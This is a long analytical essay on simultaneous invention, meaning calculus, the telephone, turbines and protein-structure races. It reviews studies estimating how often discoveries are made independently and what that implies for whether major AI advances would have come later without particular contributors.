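# Simultaneous Invention as Evidence on Whether AI Advances Were Inevitable

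## What is simultaneous invention, and why is it taken as a sign of inevitability?

Simultaneous invention, or multiple discovery, happens when two or more people working separately make the same discovery or invention at about the same time. Scholars have been collecting examples for about two centuries, and many have concluded that if several people reached a thing separately, no single one of them was necessary and the thing was bound to come. If this argument is sound, the major advances in artificial intelligence, like the telephone, would have arrived without the people who made them. A lot depends on what "bound to come" means, and the standard cases are less clear on that point than their fame suggests.

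### Calculus and the telephone

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each worked out calculus, the mathematics of continuous change, in the late seventeenth century. The sociologist William Ogburn, in *Social Change* (1922), goes by their private work and dates Newton's version to 1671 and Leibniz's to 1676. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, in *The Superorganic* (1917), goes by publication and gives 1687 for Newton and 1684 for Leibniz. Because Newton had the method first but Leibniz published first, people could dispute whether Leibniz had borrowed it. Ogburn reports that both men are usually given credit.

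The two claims to the telephone came within hours of each other. Hounshell (1981) recounts in *Two Paths to the Telephone* that Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf, applied for a US patent on 14 February 1876. Later that day Elisha Gray, a professional electrical inventor, filed a caveat, a formal notice that an inventor had a concept and meant to turn it into a working device. Both documents described a transmitter in which the voice shakes a wire in a bath of liquid, so that the circuit's resistance, and therefore its current, varies with the sound. In Bell's application this design was an afterthought to a longer account of a different instrument, and the liquid he named was mercury, a poor choice because it hardly resists current.

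Neither man had yet sent intelligible speech. In July 1875 Bell and an assistant had passed what Bell called "vocal sounds" between two instruments built from magnets and diaphragms, but only by shouting. Gray had receivers that reproduced musical tones well, and in January 1875 he had produced voice-like noises with a transmitter driven by a rotating camshaft. His speech transmitter was still only a three-day-old sketch. Bell's patent is dated 7 March 1876, and Bell first heard speech over the wire a few days later.

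Gray could have contested Bell's patent. The attorney told Gray's financial backer that filing a full application the next day would stop it, but advised against doing so. The backer wanted Gray to concentrate on the multiplex telegraph, which would carry several messages on one wire and make a lot of money. Gray had written the previous October that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present", and readily agreed not to file.

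The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, used the term "multiple" for a discovery or invention that two or more people or teams make independently. A singleton is one that, as far as anyone knows, only one person or team made. Independence means that one inventor's success did not depend on learning of the other's, which can be hard to establish. Bell heard about Gray's experiments in the spring of 1874 and, by Hounshell's account, immediately began to work faster. By 1875 each man suspected the other of spying. Beauchamp (2010), in *Who Invented the Telephone?*, cites three modern detective-style histories that take up the old allegations that Bell won the honour by fraud. Knowing that a rival exists is very different from copying the rival's device, and most writers count the telephone as a multiple, but Bell and Gray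 did not work in isolation from each other.

A base rate is how often something happened in a defined set of past cases, used as a starting estimate for a new case. The set is called the reference class. If most electrical inventions of the nineteenth century had a second independent inventor, that frequency would be a base rate for the next electrical invention, but a more doubtful one for a new drug or a piece of software. The eventual goal is to estimate the counterfactual delay, which is how much later something would have arrived without a given contributor.

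### From Kroeber to Merton

Kroeber was writing against people, including the eugenics movement, who explained the rise of civilisations by heredity. He accepted that genius exists, but held that able people turn up at a steady rate in any large population and that what they invent depends on the civilisation around them. A hundred Aristotles living in caves, he argued, would have added less to science than a dozen plodders in the twentieth century. He took simultaneous inventions as proof, because if Newton's mind were the cause of calculus, Leibniz should not have invented it too.

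His favourite case was natural selection, which Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both discovered. Kroeber imagines Wallace dying at sea and Darwin dying of an illness before publishing, and is sure that others would have done the work "immediately, as history reckons time". He names none of these others. He reasons that if Wallace was so close behind Darwin, more people must have been close behind Wallace, but two discoverers are weak evidence for that. Kroeber also says that Darwin had kept the idea private for twenty years and went public only because Wallace had arrived at it. Removing Wallace, whom the argument treats as redundant, would therefore probably have changed the date of publication.

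Kroeber makes a stronger claim about genetics. Gregor Mendel published the basic laws of heredity in 1865, and biologists ignored them. In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, rediscovered them within weeks of one another. Kroeber says that without those three, six others would have announced the same laws within another year. He concludes that biologists discovered Mendelian heredity in 1900 because they could not have discovered it at any other time. But Mendel had discovered it thirty-five years earlier. Kroeber's claim holds only if "discovery" means a discovery that others take up, and then it is hard to see what could count against it, since any neglected find can be dismissed as premature and any accepted one taken as a sign that the time was ripe.

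Ogburn was more careful. In 1922 he and Dorothy Thomas, who had been collecting the material, published a list of 148 multiples, drawn largely from histories of science. The patent scholar Mark Lemley still calls theirs the classic study in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011). Ogburn asks whether the state of mathematics in the late seventeenth century made calculus inevitable, and answers only that the double discovery suggests it did. The steamboat seems to him an easy case, since once boats and steam engines exist, somebody will put a steam engine in a boat. He is much less sure about dates, such as why the aeroplane did not come ten years earlier. It needed a light and powerful engine, which steam could not supply, but it also needed many other things, and Ogburn doubts that anyone can describe them fully enough to say when an invention should appear. He says we use the word "chance"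 for conditions we cannot describe. The wheel troubles him more because, as far as he knew, it was invented only once, although many peoples must have had rolling logs and animals to pull loads.

Ogburn anticipates that someone might answer his list with a longer list of singletons, inventions with only one known inventor. He rightly argues that the lack of a second inventor proves little, because once an invention is widely known, nobody has any reason to make it again. Other people may have been partway to the same invention when they heard the news. The apparent singleton would then be a forestalled multiple, a discovery that others would have made had the first announcement not stopped their work. But this reasoning also means that singletons can't serve as evidence for either side, at least until someone looks for the people who stopped.

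Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, took this reasoning to its limit. He hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that look like singletons (quoted in the blog essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Some of his support came from unannounced discoveries, such as the many that Henry Cavendish left unknown to his contemporaries and that later scientists made again. Such cases are better evidence than two publications at about the same time, because they come close to removing the first discoverer and seeing whether someone else makes the discovery. They support the idea that discoveries would be made again, but don't show how quickly. With the words "in principle", Merton could also count any singleton as a multiple that never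 got the chance to happen, so the general claim has to rest on finding actual people who were close to the same discovery.

In his 1963 paper, Merton described a scientific genius as someone whose discoveries other people would eventually have made, though it would have taken a good many of them. He rejected the usual choice between saying that great individuals make science and saying that the age makes it and individuals hardly matter. As evidence, he pointed to the number of separate multiples in which the same great names appear. If he was right, science would still have gained all of Newton's theorems in the long run without Newton, but each would have had to wait for a different person, and some of those people might have come late. Merton said the discoveries would be made "eventually", where Kroeber had said "immediately", and multiples are used as evidence for both claims.

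Merton also argued against the popular inference that all but one of the discoverers in a multiple were superfluous. That inference assumes that a discovery enters science as soon as somebody makes it. Published findings often go unnoticed, as Mendel's did, and a second or third announcement makes it more likely that someone will notice. So a co-discoverer can make a result matter sooner, even if it would have been found just as early without them. Merton added that a multiple is inevitable only under certain conditions, the most important being that enough competent people are working on the problem.

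### Three claims in one word

People who call an invention inevitable may mean that it would have come eventually, that it would have come at about the same time, or that it would have come in the same form. They often switch between these meanings without noticing. Evidence that an invention would have come eventually is the easiest to get, but it does not show that the invention would have come at about the same time or in the same form.

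A true multiple, an invention made independently by two or more people, is nearly enough by itself to show that the invention would have come eventually without any one of them. If Leibniz owed nothing to Newton, and would have worked much as he did without him, then a world without Newton would still have calculus. This reasoning covers only the invention in question. Extending it to an invention with one known inventor requires an analogy, whose strength depends on how common multiples are among inventions of that kind.

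The gap between the dates gives a first estimate of how long an invention would have been delayed without its first inventor. By Ogburn's dates, calculus would have arrived in 1676 instead of 1671 without Newton. By Kroeber's, which are dates of publication, losing Newton would have caused no delay, and losing Leibniz would have delayed calculus from 1684 to 1687. These delays are small, but the discoveries in a multiple can be much further apart. Merton's definition includes cases where someone unknowingly repeats a discovery years later, and Ogburn and Thomas's list includes the achromatic lens (a lens corrected for colour fringes), invented in 1729 and again in 1758. That pair supports eventual arrival as well as Newton and Leibniz do, but it is also evidence that the lens could have arrived nearly thirty years later.

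A short gap between two inventors also does not guarantee that the invention would have been only briefly delayed without the first. Bell and Gray filed within hours of each other, but Gray did not think his design was worth building. In June 1876 he watched Bell demonstrate a working telephone at the Centennial Exhibition in Philadelphia and still expected its commercial value to be limited. Hounshell thinks telegraph experts generally shared this opinion, while Bell, an amateur, believed in the telephone. Without Bell, someone else might have stepped in. Thomas Edison, as Lemley notes, was working on the same problem, and Gray's attorney might have given different advice with no rival patent in the way. A delay of some months or a few years seems more likely than one of hours, though this is only a guess.

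According to Lemley, inventors make the same invention at about the same time because they respond to the same changes. A new demand may appear that many people set out to meet, or a component such as batteries may become much cheaper, which makes previously impractical designs worth trying. Most inventions also add one step to a long series, so whoever takes the next step is likely to do so soon after the previous one. Two close dates alone might be luck, but the claim about timing has real support when there is a recent shared cause like these.

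The claim about form is the weakest, because its truth depends on how finely one describes the invention. The famous coincidence between Bell and Gray concerned their liquid transmitters, which were nearly the same device. Gray's varied the distance between the tip of a needle and an electrode below it, and Bell's, in a sketch he made after filing, varied how much of a wedge-shaped needle sat in the liquid. The first commercial telephones, in 1877, used neither design. They were improved versions of the magnet-and-diaphragm instruments that Bell had tried in 1875.

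Beauchamp goes further and argues that Bell's lawyers had to fight to establish "the telephone" as a single invention by a single man. Bell wanted to base the patent case on the continuously varying current. His attorney insisted on a broader claim to transmitting speech, which American courts read as covering every kind of telephone. A leading British electrical journal criticized this as preposterous. Many people were pursuing the invention as the lawyers described it, but far fewer were working on the same apparatus. Calculus has a milder version of this problem, since Newton and Leibniz wrote it in different notations, and students today mostly learn a descendant of Leibniz's.

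In *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?*, a 1917 reply to Kroeber, the linguist Edward Sapir explained why form should be more predictable in some fields than in others. He observed that Kroeber had chosen his examples from science and invention, where a general inevitability is easy to defend. Kroeber attributed that inevitability to a social force, but Sapir attributed much of it to the fixity of the objective world. Priestley and Scheele both found oxygen because it was there to find. Sapir thought the individual shapes the work much more in religion and art. Engineering falls somewhere between, since physics rules out most designs for a telephone but left room for at least two.

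For AI, the practical question is whether a major advance would have come later without a particular contributor, who might be one researcher, a team or a whole company. Showing that somebody else would eventually have made the advance does not answer this, because the delay could have been a month or thirty years. Even if a rival would have built the same system within a year, the contributor may have brought it forward by as much as a year. In the history of mathematics a year is barely noticeable, but it could matter a good deal to a government trying to write rules before the next system appears, or to a researcher deciding whether to join the laboratory that is building it. The delay may shrink or vanish for later work that was waiting on something else anyway, such as faster chips, or it may pass in full to everything built on the advance.

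## How often is the same thing invented more than once?

Ogburn and Thomas found 148 multiples, but that number can't show that multiples are common without a count of all discoveries, although writers often quote it as if it did. If there had been 200 discoveries in the history of science and technology, 148 would be 74% of them, but if there had been 200,000, it would be less than 0.1%. Matt Clancy, in his research review *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that the compilers of such lists never tried to survey all ideas, so their lists show only that several people can have the same one. Measuring the rate requires choosing a set of cases before knowing which of them had a second discoverer, and then checking every case.

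Researchers have estimated how often the same thing is invented more than once for famous inventions, ordinary research and patents. Their results range from 0.02% to 55%. Most of this spread has causes that are easy to identify, and the range for any particular kind of advance is narrower.

### Famous inventions

The highest figures come from a count of the best-known cases. Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, started from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which covers only inventions with profound and lasting effects worldwide. He kept those from 1800 to 1970, because the earlier record has more gaps and historians have had less time to write about later inventions. About 190 inventions remained, and he searched the history of each for other inventors. He found a parallel effort of some kind for 105 of them (55%), and more than one success or near-success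 for 72 (38%).

The two figures differ because Potter used three categories, according to how far the other inventor got. The loosest requires only that the other inventor described the same idea. When Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, it discovered that the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent for a similar device in 1926. Lilienfeld probably never built one, and almost certainly couldn't have made it work with the materials of the time. Potter would exclude someone who only wished for a solid-state amplifier, but counts Lilienfeld because his patent described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked.

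Potter also counts serious attempts that failed, if the approach was roughly right. Wilhelm Ostwald, for example, tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, which is how Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch eventually did it. Potter's strictest category includes only inventions that worked or came close, such as the jet engines of Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain, or the integrated circuits that Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented in 1959. He also quotes an account in which seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another, and he counts more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831.

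Potter tried to leave out copies. He did not count Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanizing rubber, since Hancock apparently began work after taking apart a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. But he generally accepted historians' judgment that two efforts were independent, and he did not exclude an inventor just for knowing that others were trying to invent the same thing. Some cases could have gone either way, such as Elisha Gray's telephone, which might be classed as a description or a serious attempt.

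The share of inventions with a parallel effort shows no clear trend between 1800 and 1970. Successes and near-successes may have become rarer in the twentieth century, but with only about eleven inventions per decade, the figures vary too much to tell. Potter also found little difference between electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions. This gives some reason to apply his figures outside the age of steam and telegraphy, though he groups software with electronics rather than treating it separately.

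Lemley claims much more than Potter's numbers support. He writes that two or more teams invented almost all significant new technologies at about the same time, and that the few exceptions often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. Even Potter's 55% is well short of "almost all", and he set no time limit. Lilienfeld's patent, for example, came 22 years before Bell Labs went to file its own. So 55% is the share of famous inventions for which somebody else, at some point, had at least a workable idea, and the share with a rival close behind must be smaller.

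### Ordinary research

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, asking whether they had ever been "anticipated", which scientists now call getting scooped. According to Clancy, 63% said it had happened at least once in their careers, and 16% more than once. Hagstrom also asked them about their current project, and only 1.2% said that somebody had already anticipated it. The 63% is about fifty times the 1.2% because scientists work on many projects over a career, and any of them can be scooped.

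Clancy doubles the 1.2% to about 2.5% per project, assuming that the average respondent was halfway through and that the risk stays constant. That seems fair, although the count would leave out scientists who had already abandoned a project after being beaten to the result, or who had not yet noticed that they had been beaten.

Structural biology has much better data. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each finished structure in an archive called the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used this secrecy to find true duplicates. A second team that deposits the same protein, or a very similar one, before the first team's structure becomes public can't have copied it. In 2013, for example,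 a team at the University of California, Irvine deposited the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein on 27 March, and a team at Leiden deposited the same structure on 3 April. Irvine's became public in June and Leiden's in August. Leiden had collected its X-ray data seven months before Irvine.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5%. A team had a 2.9% chance of being beaten by a rival between deposit and publication. The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed guessed 27% for a very promising project.

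The 2.9% is a careful measurement of a narrow event, and duplication in the field is probably more common. More than half of the 67,297 projects cannot have produced the first structure of their kind, because the archive contains only about 30,000 groups of similar proteins. Dividing the 1,611 races by those 30,000 groups, instead of by all projects, gives a little over 5%. Hill and Stein also excluded ties, including cases where a journal published both papers together, although these are the most simultaneous discoveries.

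They then looked separately at teams that had collected their X-ray data but had not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. Among the projects with the necessary dates, they found 1,778 of these earlier losses and 979 late ones, so including the earlier losses would nearly triple the count. Even that total leaves out teams that gave up when they heard the news. Their projects are forestalled multiples, which left no structure in the archive.

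In a 2020 study that Clancy summarises, Painter and colleagues looked for duplicates in published papers on evolutionary medicine, where a new idea often arrives as a technical term from another field. They gathered the technical vocabulary of papers from 1991 to 2006, then looked for words that first appeared between 2007 and 2011 and were used again in later years. Of 3,488 such words, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in two or more papers in the same year, though a shared word is only weak evidence of a shared idea. Sometimes the same author wrote both papers, so Clancy guesses that the true rate of independent discovery is 2–3%.

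Michaël Bikard, who explains his method in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, looks for pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite side by side, which suggests that they credit both with the same discovery. He calls these pairs idea twins and found 10,927 of them in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Clancy counts 29.3 million papers in PubMed, which gives a rate of about 0.04%. But the method can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both is available. Clancy could not tell how many papers meet these conditions. If one in ten does, the rate is about 0.4%, and if one in a hundred does, it is about 4%. Bikard's collection works well for comparing the fates of twins, which is why he built it, but it can't supply a base rate. Hill and Stein note that it also misses any race in which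 the winner took nearly all the citations.

In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) trained a model on citations between physics papers and used it to pair papers from the same year that later researchers use in similar ways. They checked the 80 most cited candidates by hand. Of these, 34 were independent simultaneous discoveries, and in another 30 one team had spread a result over several papers. The resulting figure of about 43% measures how good the model is at finding simultaneous discoveries. It doesn't show what share of important physics papers report a discovery that another team made independently, because the model had selected all 80 candidates for having a close match.

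### Patents

Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy generously counts every one as a real case of simultaneous invention. He divides by 6.3 million patent applications from 1996 to 2012, which gives a rate of about 0.02%. He describes the 6.3 million as applications that the office eventually granted, but the number looks closer to all applications filed. Using grants alone might double the rate, but only to 0.04%.

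A patent interference arises only when two inventors apply for patents on what is legally the same invention. Counts of interferences therefore omit inventors who drop an idea after hearing of a rival's patent and those who change their design enough to avoid a conflict.

Clancy also estimated a looser figure, an upper bound on how many patented inventions someone else reinvents over the following decade. He started with data from Cotropia and Schwartz on 1.4 million US patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Patent examiners cited slightly more than 200,000 of them, about 14%, when rejecting applications from 2008 to 2017 as not new. Many such rejections are minor, because applicants often claim too much at first and then narrow the claim, so Clancy wanted to count only the rejections that ended the application.

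To estimate how often a novelty rejection was fatal, Clancy used Frakes and Wasserman's data on another 1.4 million applications. Examiners rejected 56% of these for lack of novelty at some stage, and 32% never became patents. Applications fail for many reasons, but Clancy assumes that lack of novelty caused all the failures. On that assumption, 32 out of every 56 novelty rejections, or 57%, were fatal. Taking 57% of the original 14% gives 8%.

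Clancy rightly hesitates to put much weight on this number. It includes people who learned of an invention, adapted it, and failed to make their version different enough. It also leaves out everyone who searched the patent records, found the invention there and stopped. The 8% is therefore an upper limit on how often a later application fails because the idea is already taken, but not on how many inventions somebody else would have made if the original inventor had not.

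Some of these duplicates came from inventors repeating work they could not have known about. In 2000 the US patent office began publishing applications 18 months after filing, instead of waiting until it granted the patent. Lück and colleagues found that the earlier disclosure led to 5–15% fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. Most of the overlap continued after inventors could look up the pending applications, perhaps because searching patents is difficult, or because the applicants were not working independently.

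Matches between patents can also come from conversation. In *The determinants of parallel invention*, Kang and Bekkers (2022) studied the engineers who develop technical standards for mobile phone networks, using attendance records from 77 meetings between 1999 and 2010 that covered 939 people from 53 firms. When inventors from different firms had attended the same meeting, their patents were up to about five times as likely to be similar, with the likelihood reaching 2.3%. Some of these engineers would no doubt have had the same idea without meeting, but a rise of that size suggests that many multiples among people who meet regularly may not be independent.

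### Why the figures disagree

| Source | Cases | What counts as a match | Time allowed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potter | About 190 famous inventions | A workable description, a serious attempt or a success | No limit | 55% |
| Potter | The same inventions | A success or near-success | No limit | 38% |
| Clancy, from patent rejections | 1.4 million US patents | A later application that fails for lack of novelty | About a decade | 8% at most |
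| Painter and colleagues, in Clancy | 3,488 new technical words | Two papers introduce the same word | Same year | 5.6% |
| Hill and Stein | About 67,000 protein projects | A rival publishes first after the team has deposited | A few months | 2.9% |
| Hagstrom, in Clancy | 1,947 academics | Someone has anticipated the current project | The project so far | 1.2% |
| Ganguli and colleagues, in Clancy | 6.3 million US patent applications | A formal dispute over who invented first | Overlapping applications | 0.02% |

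Much of the disagreement comes from what each researcher accepted as a match. Potter's wider figure includes any workable idea, even an unbuilt transistor. Requiring a near-success instead removes almost a third of his multiples. Hill and Stein require two finished structures of closely related proteins, and a patent interference requires two legal claims to the same thing.

The length of time covered also matters, because a long period can make a small rate look large. Clancy's 8% for patents covers a decade, which works out to less than 1% a year. Hill and Stein's 2.9% for proteins is a higher rate because it covers only a few months.

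Other people usually have little time to make the same discovery independently before they hear about it. Wars have occasionally blocked the news. During the First World War, scientists waited more than a year for journals from enemy countries, and Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose work Clancy reviews, found that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. They also found that the titles of papers from the two sides grew less alike each year until the war ended. If scientists on each side had been making most of the other's discoveries anyway, their work should have stayed more similar.

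American and Soviet mathematicians also drifted apart during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it, before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. Yet Soviet mathematics doesn't seem to have transformed the field when it reached the West. Clancy, who says this is far outside his expertise, suggests that the most important ideas may have already crossed the Iron Curtain, or that mathematicians on both sides may have found them independently.

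### Important problems attract more teams

The last and probably largest reason for the disagreement is that the studies cover work of different importance. Potter studied some of the most consequential inventions in history, while the average patent or paper matters to very few people. If more teams work on problems that look valuable, important discoveries should have more duplicates, and several kinds of evidence suggest they do.

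In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that were the subject of a race received an average of 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. This comparison alone is a little suspect, since a race might draw attention to a protein that people would otherwise have ignored. To avoid this problem, their companion paper *Race to the Bottom* (2025) estimates how promising each protein looked before anyone started on it. It uses facts available in advance, such as the type of protein, its organism and how many papers already discussed it, to predict how many citations its structure would receive. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th percentile, an increase of 60%. Teams also finished them more than two months faster. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, Hill and Stein randomly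 varied how promising a project sounded, and researchers expected more competition for the promising ones.

The most popular problems can be extremely crowded. Clancy reports that the most popular group of proteins in Hill and Stein's data attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Hagstrom found that scientists with more citations were more likely to have lost a race, even after accounting for how many papers they had written. More than 150 teams were looking for a Covid-19 vaccine when Bikard wrote about idea twins during the pandemic.

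All of this concerns discoveries whose importance people can see in advance. Clancy thinks the fragile discoveries are those whose value becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter offers some evidence against this worry. His list includes inventions and discoveries that nobody recognised as important at the time, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiple invention is still high. He admits that this evidence is weak because he did not compare these cases with those whose importance was recognised at the time.

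### A count of breakthroughs

For a major advance, the most useful figure would be the share of breakthroughs that had a second discoverer. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, looked for multiples among breakthroughs using citation data on more than 40 million journal articles. They relied on the disruption index, a score for how far a paper replaces the work it builds on. For any paper, let A be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both it and its references, and C the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The score is then

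D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

The disruption score approaches 1 when later authors cite a paper without citing its sources, and it is negative when most of them cite both. Since one reference usually receives a large share of all the citations, Li and colleagues argue that a high score mainly means the paper has displaced its most-cited reference. They therefore treat high-scoring papers that share a most-cited reference as versions of one discovery. By their account, Alonzo Church's 1936 paper and Alan Turing's 1937 paper both displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on the limits of formal proof.

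Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and grouped them by most-cited reference. Most groups were small, but a few were very large. Large groups would be much rarer if every discovery had the same modest chance of attracting each extra discoverer. They found the same pattern in Merton's 264 historical multiples, in a collection of 1,434 by the psychologist Dean Simonton, and in 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank. They conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right conditions.

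The conclusion is much stronger than the result. A long tail describes how the number of discoverers varies from one discovery to another. It fits the idea that a few problems attract many researchers, but it doesn't show what share of breakthroughs had a second discoverer. Merton and Simonton set out to collect multiples, so their lists can't show that share either.

Sharing a most-cited reference is also poor evidence that two papers made the same discovery. Li and colleagues show that a high-scoring paper and its top reference belong to the same field 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance. But their fields are as broad as molecular biology, where two people can start from the same famous paper and discover quite different things. One of their main examples is also doubtful. They present Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on DNA as an independent alternative to James Watson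 and Francis Crick's, although Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data.

Kim and colleagues show that the index can also miss real multiples. In November 1974 two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, in the same issue of a journal, and each cited the other. Those two citations reduced one paper's score from 0.085 to −0.11 and the other's from 0.80 to −0.64, because anyone who later cited both papers now seemed to be citing a paper together with its source. Without the citations, the paper that scored 0.80 would have passed Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.2.

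The threshold also excludes some obvious breakthroughs. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design underlying most large language models, scores 0.03, although it is one of ten papers that Li and colleagues list as breakthroughs nominated by scientists.

### A range for a major advance

The inventions on Potter's list are the closest match for a major advance whose promise many people can see. His figures suggest a base rate of roughly 40–55% for another person or team independently reaching a workable version or seriously attempting one. The true rate could be lower, because Potter set no time limit and historians search harder for the forgotten rivals of famous inventors. It could also be higher, because rivals who gave up early often leave no record and his list includes inventions that hardly anyone was looking for.

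The chance of a near-tie is much smaller. In Hill and Stein's data, the chance of losing to a rival between deposit and publication rose from 2.9% to 8.1% when they counted only cases where one of the teams published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, a rough sign that the work was very promising. Clancy assumes 10% a year for important work, purely as an illustration. For an advance that several capable teams are already pursuing, the evidence allows only rough estimates of about 10% for a rival finishing within months and 40–55% for a serious parallel effort over a longer period. The rates for average papers and patents are too low for such a case, because hardly anyone else was trying to make most of those discoveries.

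## How reliable are the lists of simultaneous inventions?

Any count of multiples, including Potter's, depends on someone judging that two people made the same thing and that neither got it from the other. Many of these judgments are doubtful, and the mistakes usually make multiples look too common. Compilers add to this bias by searching for duplicates. News of a discovery lowers the count, because rivals who might otherwise have finished stop when they hear of it.

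### Different things under one name

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that lists of multiples confuse a type of invention with the individual inventions that belong to it. A broad enough label makes almost any invention a multiple. For example, James Rumsey propelled his steamboat with a jet of water, while Robert Fulton used paddle wheels. A list that credits both men with "the steamboat" shows that two people put an engine in a boat, but not that they solved the problem in the same way.

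The historian Edward Constant examined steam turbines and Pelton water wheels in a 1978 paper on how much technological multiples differ. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter dates Gustaf de Laval's steam turbine to 1882 and Charles Parsons's to 1884, and notes that they were different types. De Laval blew steam at very high speed onto a single wheel, which suited small, fast machines such as cream separators. Parsons let the steam expand a little at a time through many rows of blades, a design that engineers could scale up to drive power station generators.

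The Pelton wheel, which turns when a jet of water hits cups around its rim, originated in the Californian gold mines. The magazine Invention & Technology describes Samuel Knight as one of several inventors there who were experimenting with such wheels to drive hoists and ore stamps. They all had the same mountain water and machinery to run, and their wheels were much more alike than the two turbines were.

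This objection matters less if the question is when an invention would have arrived, because two devices don't have to be the same for one to do the other's job. A mine owner who couldn't buy Lester Pelton's wheel could have bought Knight's, and would have lost some efficiency but little time. Parsons's and de Laval's turbines were only partial substitutes. Without Parsons, de Laval's design would still have run small machines, but power stations would have needed someone else to work out how to expand the steam in stages. Charles Curtis and Auguste Rateau both did so in the 1890s, but by then they could see Parsons's turbines running, so their dates don't show how long they would have taken without him.

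Li and colleagues use a similar standard, functional equivalence, for papers that build on the same idea to address similar problems. They suggest that Church's account of computation could have become standard instead of Turing's and science would still have advanced. The two accounts are mathematically equivalent. But Gödel, whose work both men built on, doubted Church's definition and was convinced by Turing's, so even an exact equivalent may take longer to be accepted.

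The economist Don Patinkin proposed a much stricter standard in a 1983 paper. He would credit an author with a discovery only if it was the "central message" of the author's work. His main case was John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* (1936), whose central message, as Patinkin read it, was that changes in a country's output bring saving and investment into balance. Other economists had claimed that Michał Kalecki and a Swedish group called the Stockholm School made the discovery before Keynes. Patinkin rejected both claims. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944*, a later paper, objects that his test neglects what sociologists already knew about how knowledge develops.

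Patinkin's test seems too strict for judging whether a theory would eventually have been developed. If Kalecki had written down most of the idea, economists without Keynes would not have had to start from nothing. The test is more useful for judging when the theory would have been developed, because readers can easily miss a result that its own author treats as a side issue. Such a result may have little influence for years, until someone else makes it the subject of a book.

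The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the conservation of energy, the principle that energy changes form but never disappears. Historians often credit it to several men working separately in the 1840s, including Julius Robert Mayer, James Joule and Hermann von Helmholtz. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn found that they had not all discovered the same thing. Some had measured how much work a given amount of heat could do, while others believed in a general way that all natural forces were one. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes Kuhn's conclusion that this was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation" but the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the pieces that later made up the theory. Yehuda Elkana went further in a 1970 article, arguing that the supposed co-discoverers had been working on different problems.

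If Kuhn is right, nobody can say how many times energy conservation was discovered, and it shouldn't count as one multiple with a dozen discoverers. But his account supports the claim about timing. He thought the pieces appeared at about the same time because many people were studying engines and had recently learned new ways to turn electricity, heat and motion into one another. Hardly anyone read Mayer's 1842 paper when it came out, and without it physicists would still have had Joule's measurements and Helmholtz's mathematics within about five years.

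The historian John Hedley Brooke generalized the objection in a 1985 book review. He argued that Merton could make multiples look so frequent only by reducing subtly different discoveries to a common core that later writers had reconstructed. Brooke wanted historians to ask whether Darwin and Wallace had discovered the same doctrine, instead of assuming they had.

Some cases in mathematics survive this objection, because a theorem or formula is much more exact than "the steamboat". Whitty's most striking example is the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears in formulas for adding up powers. Takakazu Seki's account of them came out in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli's in Switzerland in 1713, both after the two men had died. Two historians who looked into possible contacts between Japanese and European mathematicians concluded that the discoveries were independent. So doubts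 about whether two inventions were really the same rule out some multiples, but not all of them.

### Inventors who were not independent

Vulcanization means heating rubber with sulphur to stop it from going sticky in summer and stiff in winter. Charles Goodyear discovered it in the United States in about 1839 but was slow to patent it. Thomas Hancock, an English manufacturer, applied for a British patent in 1843, shortly before Goodyear tried to get one. Potter notes that Hancock had apparently started from a sample of Goodyear's rubber, but from the patent records alone this looks like a perfect multiple.

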